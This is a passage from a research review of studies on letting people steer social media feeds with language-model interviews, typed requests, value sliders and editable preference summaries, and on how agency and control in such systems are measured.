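All the feeds drew on the same fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts. A language model discarded posts on irrelevant subjects and scored the rest from 0 to 1 for how well they fitted the description. Likes, recency and followed accounts had no effect on the feeds. Participants saw the top twenty posts from each of their two feeds side by side, in random order. They rated all forty posts on a seven-point scale and then said which feed they preferred.

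| How people made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured writing | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.004; chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about four times in a thousand). Structured writing had no significant advantage over it (p = 0.53). The interview group also favoured its second feed more strongly than the writing group did (p = 0.028). This comparison is a fairer test of the interview because both groups had a second attempt.

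Ratings of individual posts show the same pattern. Interviewed participants approved of 56% of the posts in their interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their baseline feed. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more approved and one fewer disliked. Structured writing made no reliable difference, and several people in that group said their two feeds were nearly the same because they had changed so little in the description.

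The interview took longer than writing, and some people complained that the interviewer was slow to reply. But participants found it no more mentally demanding than writing, and on 20-point scales they reported slightly less time pressure (2.8 versus 3.9) and more success at the task (17.1 versus 15.1).

An earlier version of the interview did less well in a study with 102 people. Of those interviewed, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% the baseline, although they approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feed and 60% of those in the baseline. Popowski and colleagues then told the interviewer to aim for a more suitable level of detail and added the question about how much each preference mattered. The overall preference for interview feeds therefore seems to depend on the interview's design.

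All these comparisons are between two custom feeds. No participant compared the interview feed with their usual feed, which would have included posts from people they knew and drawn on years of their behaviour.

### What the interview added

One participant's baseline description asked for unbiased, reliable and well-sourced news that they would not have to worry was fake. After the interview, the specification set out bands of scores:

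| Score | Posts that earn it (abridged) |
|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | An update on US politics or the courts that gives verified facts in two to four sentences, with brief background and a link to a reputable source |
| 0.5–0.7 | Facts and a link, but little background |
| 0.3–0.5 | An accurate summary that names its source without linking to it |
| 0.1–0.2 | A calm, headline-like fact with no link or context |
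| 0 | False claims, rumours presented as fact, pure opinion |

It also lowered the score of posts with partisan framing, words in capitals, long runs of statistics or no clear relevance to the United States. Much of this spells out what "well-sourced" might mean, but the restriction to the United States is new. It matters whether the participant asked for that restriction or only accepted it, because posts about a major war abroad could now drop out of the feed.

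In another case, the interview obtained information that the system needed and could not have guessed from the participant's original description. The participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. The participant answered northeast Ohio and received a feed of local business, roadworks and events, which they found more relevant than the baseline.

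Some of the improvement from the news specification may have come from clearer instructions to the ranking model, even if the interviewer had learned little about the person. The specification's score bands and examples suit a model that has to give each post a number, whereas the baseline was a couple of ordinary sentences. To check this, the researchers would have needed another group, for whom a model expanded the baseline description without asking any questions.

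### Why interviewed people rated their first feed lower

Everyone wrote the baseline description before being randomly assigned, so the baseline feeds should have been about equally good in both groups. Yet people who had been interviewed rated their baseline posts lower than people in the writing group did. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the writing group (p = 0.012).

Interviewed people rated interview posts higher than baseline posts, but no higher than the writing group rated its own baseline posts. On the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model, if interviewed people's ratings of baseline posts are set at 0, their ratings of interview posts are 0.25 and the writing group's ratings of its baseline posts are 0.31. Popowski and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is too small to mean much. But the comparison suggests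 that the interview changed which feed people preferred without leaving them more satisfied than people who had never been interviewed.

Popowski and colleagues suspect that the interview made people reflect. Suppose Joan has just realised that she wants figures she can check. She will now notice when a post about the council has none and rate it lower, and that rating may more accurately show what she wanted all along.

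The interview may also have changed Joan's taste. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and the researchers accept that suggestions help shape preferences. If Joan had never cared about figures until an example mentioned them, the interview would have created some of the dissatisfaction that the resulting feed then relieved.

The study's design could also have produced the difference. The feeds weren't labelled by method, but participants may have guessed which one came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. That would explain the baseline's low ratings, but it would also tend to raise the interview feed's ratings, and interviewed people rated both of their feeds lower than the writing group rated its feeds. Tiredness after a longer session and raised expectations both fit better. An interviewer that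 asks exactly how much sarcasm someone would like implies that it can deliver that amount, but the stock of 20,000 miscellaneous posts often didn't allow it to.

Reflection, altered taste and raised expectations could each explain the results, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. An earlier experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues found no comparable change in how often people said yes to test cases after talking to a model, but its groups were much smaller.

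In a follow-up, researchers could interview people about one feed and have them rate posts for another. If an interview about council news also lowered someone's ratings of gardening posts, tiredness or general fussiness would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also have the interviewer use different examples with two groups. If each group's standards matched the examples it was given, the interview would be partly shaping people's tastes.

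### Over-specified feeds

Many people who preferred their baseline feed found the interview feed too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive", and others thought the baseline was broader or better balanced.

Part of the problem is that each added requirement reduces the number of suitable posts. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 posts are about football, and a participant adds four requirements, each of which 30% of the remaining posts meet. The number of suitable posts falls to 300, then 90, then 27, then 8. The feed needs twenty, so the ranking model has to fill the other twelve places with posts that fit some of the description but perhaps not the part the person cares about most. Something like this may have happened to a participant who wanted Star Wars posts in both feeds. The baseline feed contained more of them, and the interview feed included posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars.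 A few participants got no posts.

Popowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting the number of questions, telling the interviewer to accept broad answers, and filtering loosely for relevance. But people will answer questions they have no strong feelings about, and the system may then treat their answers as rules. The interviewer also had no information about which posts were available, so it could invite people to ask for kinds of posts that were scarce.

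The ranking method probably made the repetition worse. It scored each post separately, so seven similar posts could all score highly, and it had no later re-ranking step to spread them out, as a large platform would. The baseline feeds also lacked that step, but a vague description lets in some variety by accident. A designer could reduce repetition without shortening the interview by adding a rule for variety or telling people when too few posts match.

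Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, found a related problem in searches for live events. Residents of New York and New Jersey searched several thousand events in New York City for one they would like to attend, with a chance of winning tickets to it. The researchers randomly assigned them ordinary filters, a chat interface, or both. They then used a bidding procedure, in which honesty is the best strategy, to measure how much people valued the event they chose.

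People who used chat alone spent 26% more time than the others, were less satisfied, and valued their chosen event less. Filters with chat did about as well as filters alone, and newer language models did not improve the results. Without a menu, people asked for events they assumed were on sale. They searched too narrowly or for things the catalogue did not contain, and often settled for one of the first suggestions. People who wanted a particular artist or team did just as well with chat. Chat did worse mainly for people who were browsing with nothing definite in mind, which is closer to how people read a feed.

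The chat tool answered requests rather than interviewing people, so this is only indirect evidence about interviews. Still, people in both experiments had to describe what they wanted without seeing what was available. An interviewer for Joan's feed could show her a dozen real posts from the past week before asking her to rule anything out.

### Recognising values in a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested feeds ranked using numbers instead of sentences. As in the slider system described earlier, they ranked posts by how strongly each expressed some of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The posts came from participants' own X feeds, so people judged the kind of material they normally saw.

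In an experiment in March 2025, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, the researchers took about 270 posts from a participant's X feed and ranked them by one of that person's strongest values. They showed the participant the top twenty beside the top twenty in X's order, and asked which feed contained more content that reflected the value. Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of 564 rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

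People recognised the feeds for some values much more often than others. They identified the feed ranked for equality and justice in 89% of 55 rounds, but the one ranked for freedom to decide one's own actions in only 62% of 71. The value with the highest weight in Joan's imagined record was avoiding upsetting other people, and people identified its feed in 47% of 17 rounds, which is no better than chance. A slider for that value might move many posts without Joan noticing any change in the kind of content she sees.

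In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Depending on their group, they could move one to five sliders, or all 19. They then had to pick out the feed that used their own settings from new sets of posts.

A correct choice may be a lucky guess, so the raw percentages exaggerate how often people really recognised a feed. If people either recognise it or guess at random, the share of rounds with real recognition is twice the share of correct answers, minus one:

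| What determined the ranking | Correct choices | Real recognition, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire, at full weight | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider that the participant set | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several sliders that the participant set | 61.5% | 23% |

Recognition fell once people moved more than one slider, but did not fall significantly further when they moved even more sliders. Participants partly chose how many sliders to move, so the drop may also reflect differences between people. Either way, someone with several values in mind would often be unable to tell from twenty posts whether the system had followed their settings, which makes the settings hard to correct.

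Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the settings matched the questionnaire moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. The resulting order of posts had almost no relation to X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be identical). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, but that is premature, because any ranking that ignores engagement might differ from X's this much, and the researchers never asked which feed people would rather read. X's algorithm also still influenced the new feeds, since it had already chosen all the posts.

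### Typed requests for films

Carroll and colleagues recruited 19 users of the film site Letterboxd to try CTRL-Rec, which factors a user's typed request into an ordinary recommender's score, and asked them how satisfied they were. Each person spent eight minutes looking for good recommendations with genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for requests. The researchers compared each person's experience with and without the box, and varied the order to balance the effects of practice.

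| Measure | Filters and typed requests | Filters only | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% | Yes |

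The largest difference is in ease of expression. This is the least surprising result, since no combination of genre and decade can describe a mood. The gain in satisfaction is smaller but is better evidence about the recommended films. So is the fall in films people had already seen, because recommendations based on past ratings tend to favour familiar films.

Carroll and colleagues observed no reduction in engagement and conclude that the requests did not reduce it. But with 19 people and eight minutes per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction. "Interested" is also a weak measure of engagement, because it records a plan to watch a film, which people often don't carry out. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of whom the researchers knew, and could see which version had the new feature.

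The higher rating for control is also hard to interpret, because people can feel in control of something they barely affect. The simulated tests described earlier show that requests do change the recommendations. Researchers could give some participants a text box with a much weaker effect on the recommendations, to learn how much of the feeling of control came from the results and how much from having a place to type.

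One participant found a way to avoid over-specification. She started with a detailed request, then decided "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want" and thought a vaguer request might serve her better. She could revise her request because the new films appeared at once. Participants in the Bluesky experiment could correct the specification before seeing the feed, but not afterwards.

### Trials on live feeds

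People who like a feed on the day they make it may tire of it within a week, so researchers have to study people using the system over time. A few groups reported such trials in 2026.

Xu and colleagues at Meta tested Shape Your Feed with randomly selected adults in the United States and Canada for several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for the system's memory of older preferences to expire. When people could choose between fixed reasons for disliking a post, such as "spam", and reasons a language model had written for that post, they chose the model's reasons 76% of the time. Dismissals and dislikes fell slightly, and consumption of content on new interests rose by 0.16%.

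This is good evidence that feedback in words can slightly improve a large feed, and that the improvement can last. Xu and colleagues note that few users give any explicit feedback, so the effect on those who do may be larger than the average. But the trial tested only the buttons, and the published outcomes are all actions in the app. They don't measure whether people thought their time was better spent or would endorse the new feed on reflection. Nor do the randomised tests of CLEAR by Guo and colleagues, which measured whether users received matching videos.

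Barua and colleagues asked people more about their experience, but studied only 15 participants, mostly young adults. The participants used YouTube Shorts in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had Compass, which asks people about videos as they scroll and keeps adjusting the feed to their answers. The other seven could state the same kinds of preference, but had to open a separate page to revise them or realign the feed. The researchers assigned people to the two versions alternately instead of at random.

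Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the seven people in the comparison group made one refinement in total. Of the videos Compass users saw, 49% matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in the comparison group. Some of this gap arises because Compass inserts matching videos when YouTube doesn't supply enough. The gap was present from the start and narrowed slightly with each session.

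Compass users reported more control over their feeds (5.28 against 4.19). They also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but those differences were not statistically reliable. With so few people, a real benefit could have gone undetected. It may also be that people don't value their time on a feed much more even when it matches their requests much better and feels more controllable. Barua and colleagues treat their results as suggestive.

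Researchers can run much larger trials without a platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), they built a browser extension that intercepted people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit and could reorder them or add posts. They randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking algorithms or a control group. The researchers chose the algorithms, so the trial did not test feeds that people describe for themselves, but a similar extension could deliver such feeds.

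Keeping participants would be difficult. In that trial, 17,095 people installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. If people who disliked a conversational feed removed the extension first, a survey of those who remained would make the feed look better than it was. Researchers would need to follow up the people who left, or at least compare how many left each group.

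Researchers would also need a measure of agency that doesn't depend on whether people feel in control. They could ask a participant in the morning what she hopes to read that evening and for how long, then compare her answer with what she does. If she plans to read local news for twenty minutes but spends an hour reading insults, the feed has not helped her direct her attention, even if she rates its controls highly. Plans can be mistaken too, so the researchers should ask her the next day whether she would change her plan or what she did.

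## Close studies of small groups of users

Interviews about what people planned, did and later regretted take a lot of time, so researchers usually interview only a few people. Studies this small can show how a problem arises, including which button someone pressed, what they expected it to do, and what they tried when the feed didn't change. They can't show how common the problem is. Average ratings leave out most of this detail, since two people who both rate a feed four out of seven may have opposite complaints about it.

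### Putting a feed into words

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 users of the social network Bluesky for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. The participants, all but one of them academics, built feeds with a tool also called Bonsai and used them in their ordinary browsing. They gave 45-minute interviews at the start and end of the study.

Bonsai builds a feed in four steps that the user can see and change. In the planning step, the user describes the feed, and a language model suggests sources and lists what to include and what to limit. The tool then collects recent posts from those sources. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the list, and the tool discards posts that score 0. Finally, the tool ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses. Joan could see that her feed drew on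 a particular newspaper's account and remove only that account.

With Bonsai, participants could like a post or follow a person without changing their feed, a benefit that emerged in the interviews and that ratings of posts would probably not have shown. On ordinary feeds, some had been careful about what they liked, because a like might bring more of the same. Others had followed colleagues out of politeness and then had to read their posts.

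Some people felt uncomfortable writing down what they wanted. One participant wanted less news about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through it could not avoid it. Another thought ordinary feeds had always put them in an echo chamber, but still felt bad about writing the rules for one. If Joan feels the same way, she may give an agent a more respectable answer than the one she would act on.

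Some wishes were hard to put into words. One person tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Others suggested giving the system examples of posts they liked instead of describing them.

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied people who know their feed has gone stale but can't say what they want instead. The researchers, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, held hour-long sessions with 12 daily users of video and lifestyle feeds. All 12 had noticed repetition, and nine said they had wanted something different but couldn't name it. One described opening the search box and staring at it.

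Their system, RED-REC, therefore starts the conversation. After someone has scrolled past about 20 items, it offers an observation, such as that three-quarters of the feed is food and fashion. It then suggests a few directions to click on, asks at most one further question, and gradually mixes in new content. In the sessions, all 12 participants began by clicking an option, though four wanted to type once they had a direction. Most thought the system should comment after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in having to ask for its analysis, and found a comment after every refresh intrusive.

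Xie and Qi then ran a laboratory study with 28 people. Participants explored an average of 7.4 categories of content with RED-REC, compared with 4.1 when they had to start a chat themselves. They also rated its discoveries as more serendipitous. But a person may click on "travel" only because it is one of four options, so the number of categories explored is weak evidence that the system found what they wanted.

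A chat that the user starts can still help someone who has a question about their feed. Xie and Qi cite TKGPT, a chatbot that let people talk to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and report that it improved users' understanding of the algorithm and sense of agency.

### When a system misses the reason

Even people who know what they want may find that a control records the wrong reason for it. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) observed this in two studies in which participants thought aloud while building Bluesky feeds. In the first, seven people spent about an hour using keyword and author filters and numerical weights that moved posts up or down. In the second, ten people spent about 75 minutes trying three versions of an expanded tool. Most participants in both studies worked or studied in science or technology.

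| Version | What a person could do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Press buttons on a post to see more or less like it |
| Middle | Also write filters or plain-language requests, and edit a list of recorded preferences |
| Full | Also match posts by meaning, click on topics inside a post, set weights, see explanations and undo changes |

With the basic version, eight of the ten people reacted to a post for a reason other than its topic. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Another marked down a post because its source wasn't credible.

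The middle version let people state a reason, but it mostly matched exact words. One participant asked for academic papers and got a filter for the word "academic", which a post announcing a new paper might not contain. Another excluded a dietary term, which emptied the feed. In the full version, the same person switched that rule to matching by meaning, and the posts came back.

The most useful addition in the full version was a small feature that let people click on a topic inside a post to show what they were reacting to. One participant found a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other.

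None of the versions let people control the mix of posts directly. Users could ask for more gardening or less football, but not for a feed in which no subject took up more than a third of the space. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted about a tenth of the feed to be unaffected by their instructions.

### The work of maintaining a feed

Bonsai's participants responded to their first feeds in three ways. Four kept refining them and thought the results justified the effort. Five found the first feed good enough and changed little. The remaining six were disappointed, and either gave up on the feed or built another. One of them had asked for people who lived nearby and for accounts that their own contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either, but suggested content anyway. It would have been more helpful if it had told the participant it couldn't meet the request.

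How much work people found reasonable depended partly on what they were used to. One participant who had built feeds with other tools said Bonsai did in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. People who had used only ordinary feeds were comparing Bonsai with feeds that took no work. One of them said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", but also wanted to stay lazy.

Barua and colleagues designed Compass, the browser tool for YouTube Shorts, to bring this work into the feed. If someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass offers to record a preference against such videos. When it cannot determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it asks the user. It also occasionally summarizes what the person has been watching.

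The location of these prompts made a large difference. Compass's eight users made 92 refinements over the ten days, 73 of them inside the feed. The comparison group had to leave the feed to make changes, and one person in it forgot that the tool existed. People in that group also had a button for realigning the feed with their preferences, but they pressed it fewer than two times on average.

Prompts beside a video also tend to keep people's attention on that video. Compass users mostly recorded preferences about topics, and seldom about variety, pace or compulsive use. A similar tool might prompt Joan about every post that insults the council but never reveal that her real trouble is reading them at bedtime.

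Quick reactions can also create work later. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the maintenance that builds up when stored preferences together no longer reflect what a person wants. Suppose Joan presses "less like this" on a repeated story about the car park, a report of a burglary and a dull article from the local paper. The system records that she wants less about car parks, less about crime and less from that paper. Two months later the council votes on another car park, and she hears nothing about it. To fix this, she has to notice that something is missing and work out which stored preferences are hiding it.

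One participant in the second Pilot study predicted that their own quick reactions would spoil the feed and that they would have to fix it every couple of days. Another cleaned up the list of preferences before adding to it, since new requests would conflict with the bad ones already there. Seven of the ten participants expected to use the buttons constantly but open the list only every week or two.

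Goyal and colleagues suggest that each entry should show where it came from, how old it is and what effect it has had. Temporary preferences could expire, and the system could point out contradictions. These ideas seem sensible, but the participants were predicting their behaviour after little more than an hour's use. Only a longer trial could show how fast the debt builds up and whether people would clear it.

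### Why trust depended on repair

Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, although Goyal and colleagues had expected more controls to mean more effort. Not knowing whether a change would work, and having to fix it when it didn't, bothered them more than pressing extra buttons. One person spent longer on a richer version but said it felt like less effort because they could direct it.

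Trust didn't rise steadily with the number of controls either. Eight people agreed that they trusted the basic version's interpretation of what they wanted, six the middle version's, and nine the full version's. The middle version offered many more ways to express a preference than the basic one, but it showed people only the rules they had written, not what those rules did.

With ten participants, these differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own. The order of the trials also mattered. Everyone used the basic version first, then half tried the middle version before the full one and half did the reverse. Seven of the ten preferred whichever of those two they tried first. What people said when something went wrong is stronger evidence.

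Participants usually noticed problems by reading the feed. One person asked for a little more food content and got a feed that was almost entirely about food. Another discovered that a filter had no matches, and said that without this information people would "just start piling on filters". Most participants didn't want numbers beside every post while reading, but they liked summaries, such as the share of available posts their settings hid.

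A mistaken click can weaken a user's trust in a recommender. One participant meant to press "rarely show" on one post but pressed it on the post below. When the unwanted post came back, the participant thought the system had ignored them, although it had applied the click correctly. They said they would tolerate about two more failures before giving up. A record of the last few clicks, shown next to the posts they affected, might have revealed the mistake.

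Bonsai's users had similar trouble, even though every step of its process was visible. They could usually connect a post to one of their requests, but often couldn't tell which source had supplied it. One person therefore didn't know whether to remove a search, give it more weight or leave it alone.

### How a fluent but wrong portrait wins acceptance

If Joan asks for canal news and gets football, she can see the mistake, but an error in a description of her values is harder to spot. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. The chats spanned 24 days on average, followed by an interview of up to two hours with each participant.

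In the interviews, the researchers showed participants three things a language model had produced from their chats: a map of the topics they had discussed, answers to personal questions written in the participant's voice, and an attempt to fill in a 57-item values questionnaire for them, with a reason for each answer. The participants had already completed the same questionnaire themselves. By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values.

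The portraits were less accurate than this suggests. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the model's answers were within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, compared with 44% for two answers picked at random. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's.

One participant had scored 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave him a 2, explaining in the first person that this was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." The subject had never come up in his chats with Day, and the model had treated his silence as indifference.

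When he reads the explanation, he may search his memory for times when he worried about national security and find few. The statement about his thoughts is then true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. People rarely think about things that seem safe, and he might care a great deal if his country became unstable.

The model may also have been right. Another participant gave herself a 5 for caring about nature, while the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cared about nature but did little to protect it. Yet the questionnaire asked how important nature was to her, and a person can value something without acting on it. Neither her agreement nor his establishes which score was better.

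A model's mistakes can be more convincing when it writes in a style the person recognizes as their own. The model gave its reasons in the first person and imitated participants' habits of speech, and participants paid close attention to whether an answer sounded like them. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their "like me" rating did not separate a person's position from their way of expressing it. An answer could therefore score well for its tone even if it got the person's values wrong.

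Vague statements can also seem personal. When a model answered participants' own questions using randomly chosen values, participants gave the answers an average score of 3.7 out of 6. Answers based on the person's chats scored 4.8, and answers designed to express the opposite of the person's values scored 2.3. Participants could recognise an opposite, but they often gave middling scores to pleasant, general answers. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such descriptions of oneself as accurate the Barnum effect.

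Participants rejected many of the model's claims. One laughed when it used a cheap kebab as evidence of how little he cared about wealth. Another had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model concluded with 95% confidence that avoiding shame was very important to her. She disagreed, because she didn't much care what other people thought. These examples suggest that people can defend views they are already clear about and are easier to persuade when they have no ready answer, though Yun and colleagues didn't test this.

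They recommend showing the messages behind each inference, how uncertain it is, and the reasons for and against it. For the question about national security, the most useful evidence would have been a plain statement that the subject never came up.

### What people do with an editable portrait

In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) let people correct written descriptions of their tastes. For eight weeks in 2025, the film site MovieLens offered 1,775 active users a short summary of their recent interests, lasting likes and lasting dislikes. A language model wrote the summaries from each person's ratings. This group is far larger than those in the other studies, but only 26 people completed the final survey.

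Of the 1,775 users, 216 edited their summary at least once. They kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about lasting likes, but removed or completely rewrote more than half of those about dislikes. One user, whose summary listed a dislike of films with "strong female characters, such as Sarah Michelle Gellar", replaced this with "Reality TV is garbage".

Most of these mistakes probably didn't come from misreporting the data. The researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the topics their software had found in people's ratings, and 98% were faithful. But ratings can be a poor guide to taste, so a summary can match them and still be wrong about the person. One person had rated films they'd watched with others, and those ratings didn't reflect their own taste. A low rating may also mean that a film was a bad example of something the viewer usually enjoys.

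The other 1,559 people left their summaries unedited. Opening the page was voluntary, so some may never have seen their summary, although Sun and colleagues describe them as having read and reflected on it. Others may have agreed with it, or disagreed and left it uncorrected. An agent that treated Joan's silence as approval would repeat the error in the question about national security.

After adjusting for earlier activity, Sun and colleagues found that people who edited a summary once went on to view 226% more films on the site than people who never edited one. They suggest that editing deepened people's involvement. But there was no control group, and someone whose interest in films was growing that spring would have been more likely both to edit a summary and to look at films. Edits also fell after the second week. The researchers read this as a sign that the summaries were coming to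 match people's views, but the novelty may have worn off.

There is better evidence that the exercise helped some users describe their tastes, though it comes from very few people. Sun and colleagues compared what four users wrote about themselves before and after the trial. One first wrote in general terms about going through phases of different genres. Afterwards, they described choosing well-acted comedy or suspense according to mood, or working through a foreign director's films. The descriptions generally became more specific, although one person mostly named two films.

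### What measures of agency record

Researchers have tried to measure agency through people's feelings, their effort, their corrections and their approval of the result. Each measure is useful, but factors other than agency could also affect it.

| Measure | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | Compass users rated it higher than the comparison group did | Prompts and notices could reassure people whatever their effect |
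| Ease of use | Compass scored 84.1 out of 100, the comparison version 83.2 | People who seldom opened the tool had little to find difficult |
| Typing | A median of 0 characters with RED-REC and 73 with a chat the user had to start | People may have settled for an option that was close enough |
| Corrections | Compass users refined their preferences far more often than the comparison group | The system may have made more mistakes |
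| Approval | 15 of 20 people preferred the chart based on their own survey answers | They may have recognised the answers they had given |

People don't always see effort as a drawback, although it counts as one in workload questions. One participant in the second Pilot study said that thinking about the feed was "effort that I like". In the 400-person feed experiment, people found being interviewed no more mentally demanding than writing, even though it took longer. A useful survey would have separate questions about time, difficulty, interruption and whether the effort was worthwhile. In the Pilot study, for instance, one person said the controls interfered with reading in the basic version, three in the middle version and five in the full version, but overall effort didn't rise in the same way.

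Goyal and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they rated eight statements about each version, and found that participants interpreted one simple statement in two opposite ways. They therefore warn against using that statement to compare the versions. A larger survey would have produced a more precise average, but it would still have combined answers to two different questions.

The number of corrections people make is hard to interpret without knowing what needed correcting. Five people made few changes to their Bonsai feeds because they were satisfied, while some of the disappointed participants stopped using theirs. A count of edits could fail to distinguish the two groups. In the second Pilot study, three people noticed a fault, knew how to fix it and chose not to. Instead of counting edits, researchers could record how many errors a person noticed, how many they tried to fix, and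 how many of the fixes worked.

Later approval would be more informative than immediate approval, because the appeal of a new tool or a flattering description may fade. Bonsai's second interview, usually about 11 days after the first, partly addresses this. But people who had just spent time building a feed might defend it, and only interviews months later could show whether they still wanted what they had asked for.

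### Feeling in control and being in control

Joan controls her feed to the extent that changing her instructions changes the feed as she intended, and that she can notice and undo a mistake. She could feel in control when she isn't. If she adds "no personal insults" to her profile and the agent replies "Done", she may be pleased even if the ranking ignores the new line. The insults might also become rarer that week because the council is on holiday, which could make her instruction seem to have worked.

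The MovieLens trial was unusual in that people could rewrite their summaries without affecting the site's recommendations. The model used their edits when it next updated the text. El Malki and colleagues worry about "user agency theatre", in which companies offer seldom-used controls that give an impression of agency but change little.

People can also have control without feeling it, as the participant with the mistaken click did. Some of Bonsai's users already felt in control of engagement-based feeds because they were careful about what they clicked. They may have been right, but they could not see what the feed would have shown them if they had clicked differently.

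To measure a control's effect, researchers need to estimate that missing feed. Suppose insults make up 30% of Joan's feed before she asks for fewer, and 12% a week later. The researchers rank the second week's posts again without her request, and insults make up 14%. Her request accounts for only 2 of the 18 percentage points, and the quiet week accounts for most of the rest. Pilot is well suited to this test because it stores a pool of posts and applies fixed rules to them. The test is harder on a platform that learns from clicks, because Joan's request changes what she sees and therefore what she clicks on, which changes her next feed.

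Researchers could then randomly vary whether a person's edits affect the ranking and whether the interface confirms those edits. If confirmation raised people's sense of control just as much when the edits did nothing, their ratings of control would mostly reflect the interface. Participants would have to agree in advance that some controls might not work, and researchers would have to tell them afterwards which ones didn't.

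Some systems have large effects because they act for the user. Compass steered YouTube's recommendations by watching and liking videos in a background tab, an average of 21.5 times per participant. The comparison version did so 5.9 times, because it acted only when someone created a preference or pressed a button. Compass's users chose the goals and saw notices of its actions, but they didn't approve each one. A test of their control should therefore check whether they could stop Compass or change its direction, as well as whether their feeds matched their requests.

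Goyal and colleagues propose planting errors in people's profiles to see whether they can repair them. A researcher might, with Joan's consent, add "not interested in local politics" to her profile, then record whether she notices the change in her feed, finds the false line and gets her council news back by deleting it. Goyal and colleagues also propose measuring "memory edit fidelity", which is how reliably editing a visible record changes later rankings and explanations.

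A similar test could show how strongly a person's approval of a portrait supports its accuracy. A month after the interview, Joan could look at an unlabelled list of sentences she wrote, sentences the agent suggested and she accepted, and sentences from a stranger's profile. The stranger's sentences should be bland and plausible, because participants in Yun and colleagues' study easily rejected the opposites of their own values. If Joan approved the stranger's sentences nearly as often as the agent's, her approval would be weak evidence that the agent had understood her.

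## What companies have released

Between February and October 2026, Meta, Google and Bluesky launched or expanded six products that let people tell a feed what they want in their own words. Researchers had mostly tested the idea on volunteers who agreed to spend time on it, whereas these products have to work for people who opened an app to look at something else. The products differ in how much a person can say, how long the system acts on it, and whether it asks questions back.

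### Changing an existing feed

Threads, Meta's text-based social network, has the simplest version. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature in February for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's examples include asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. Users can also view their requests in the app and switch them off, according to Particle.news' *Threads Launches ‘Dear Algo’ to Let Users Steer Feeds for Three Days*.

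Three days is about right for a request about a basketball game, but Joan would have to repeat hers about the council twice a week. A bigger drawback is that requests are public. Some of Bonsai's users felt uncomfortable writing down what they wanted even in private, so Joan might not make a request that her neighbours could read.

Because requests are public, users can repost someone else's to apply it to their own feed. This may help people who recognise what they want only when they see it, but it also makes it easy to adopt a stranger's request without checking whether it suits them.

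Instagram's Your Algorithm starts with a list of the topics it infers a person is most interested in, and the person can add or remove topics. Instagram first tested it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, as Social Media Today reported, and then to the main feed in June. Your Algorithm closely resembles CLEAR, the editable list of interests that Guo and colleagues at Meta described.

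With a list, people don't have to fill in a blank box, which some of the users Xie and Qi studied struggled to do. But the guesses come from behaviour, so "local politics" might be at the top of Joan's list because of her angry evenings. She could keep the topic or remove it, but neither would give her what she wants, which is the news without the insults. In June the tool covered only topics, though Instagram was working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

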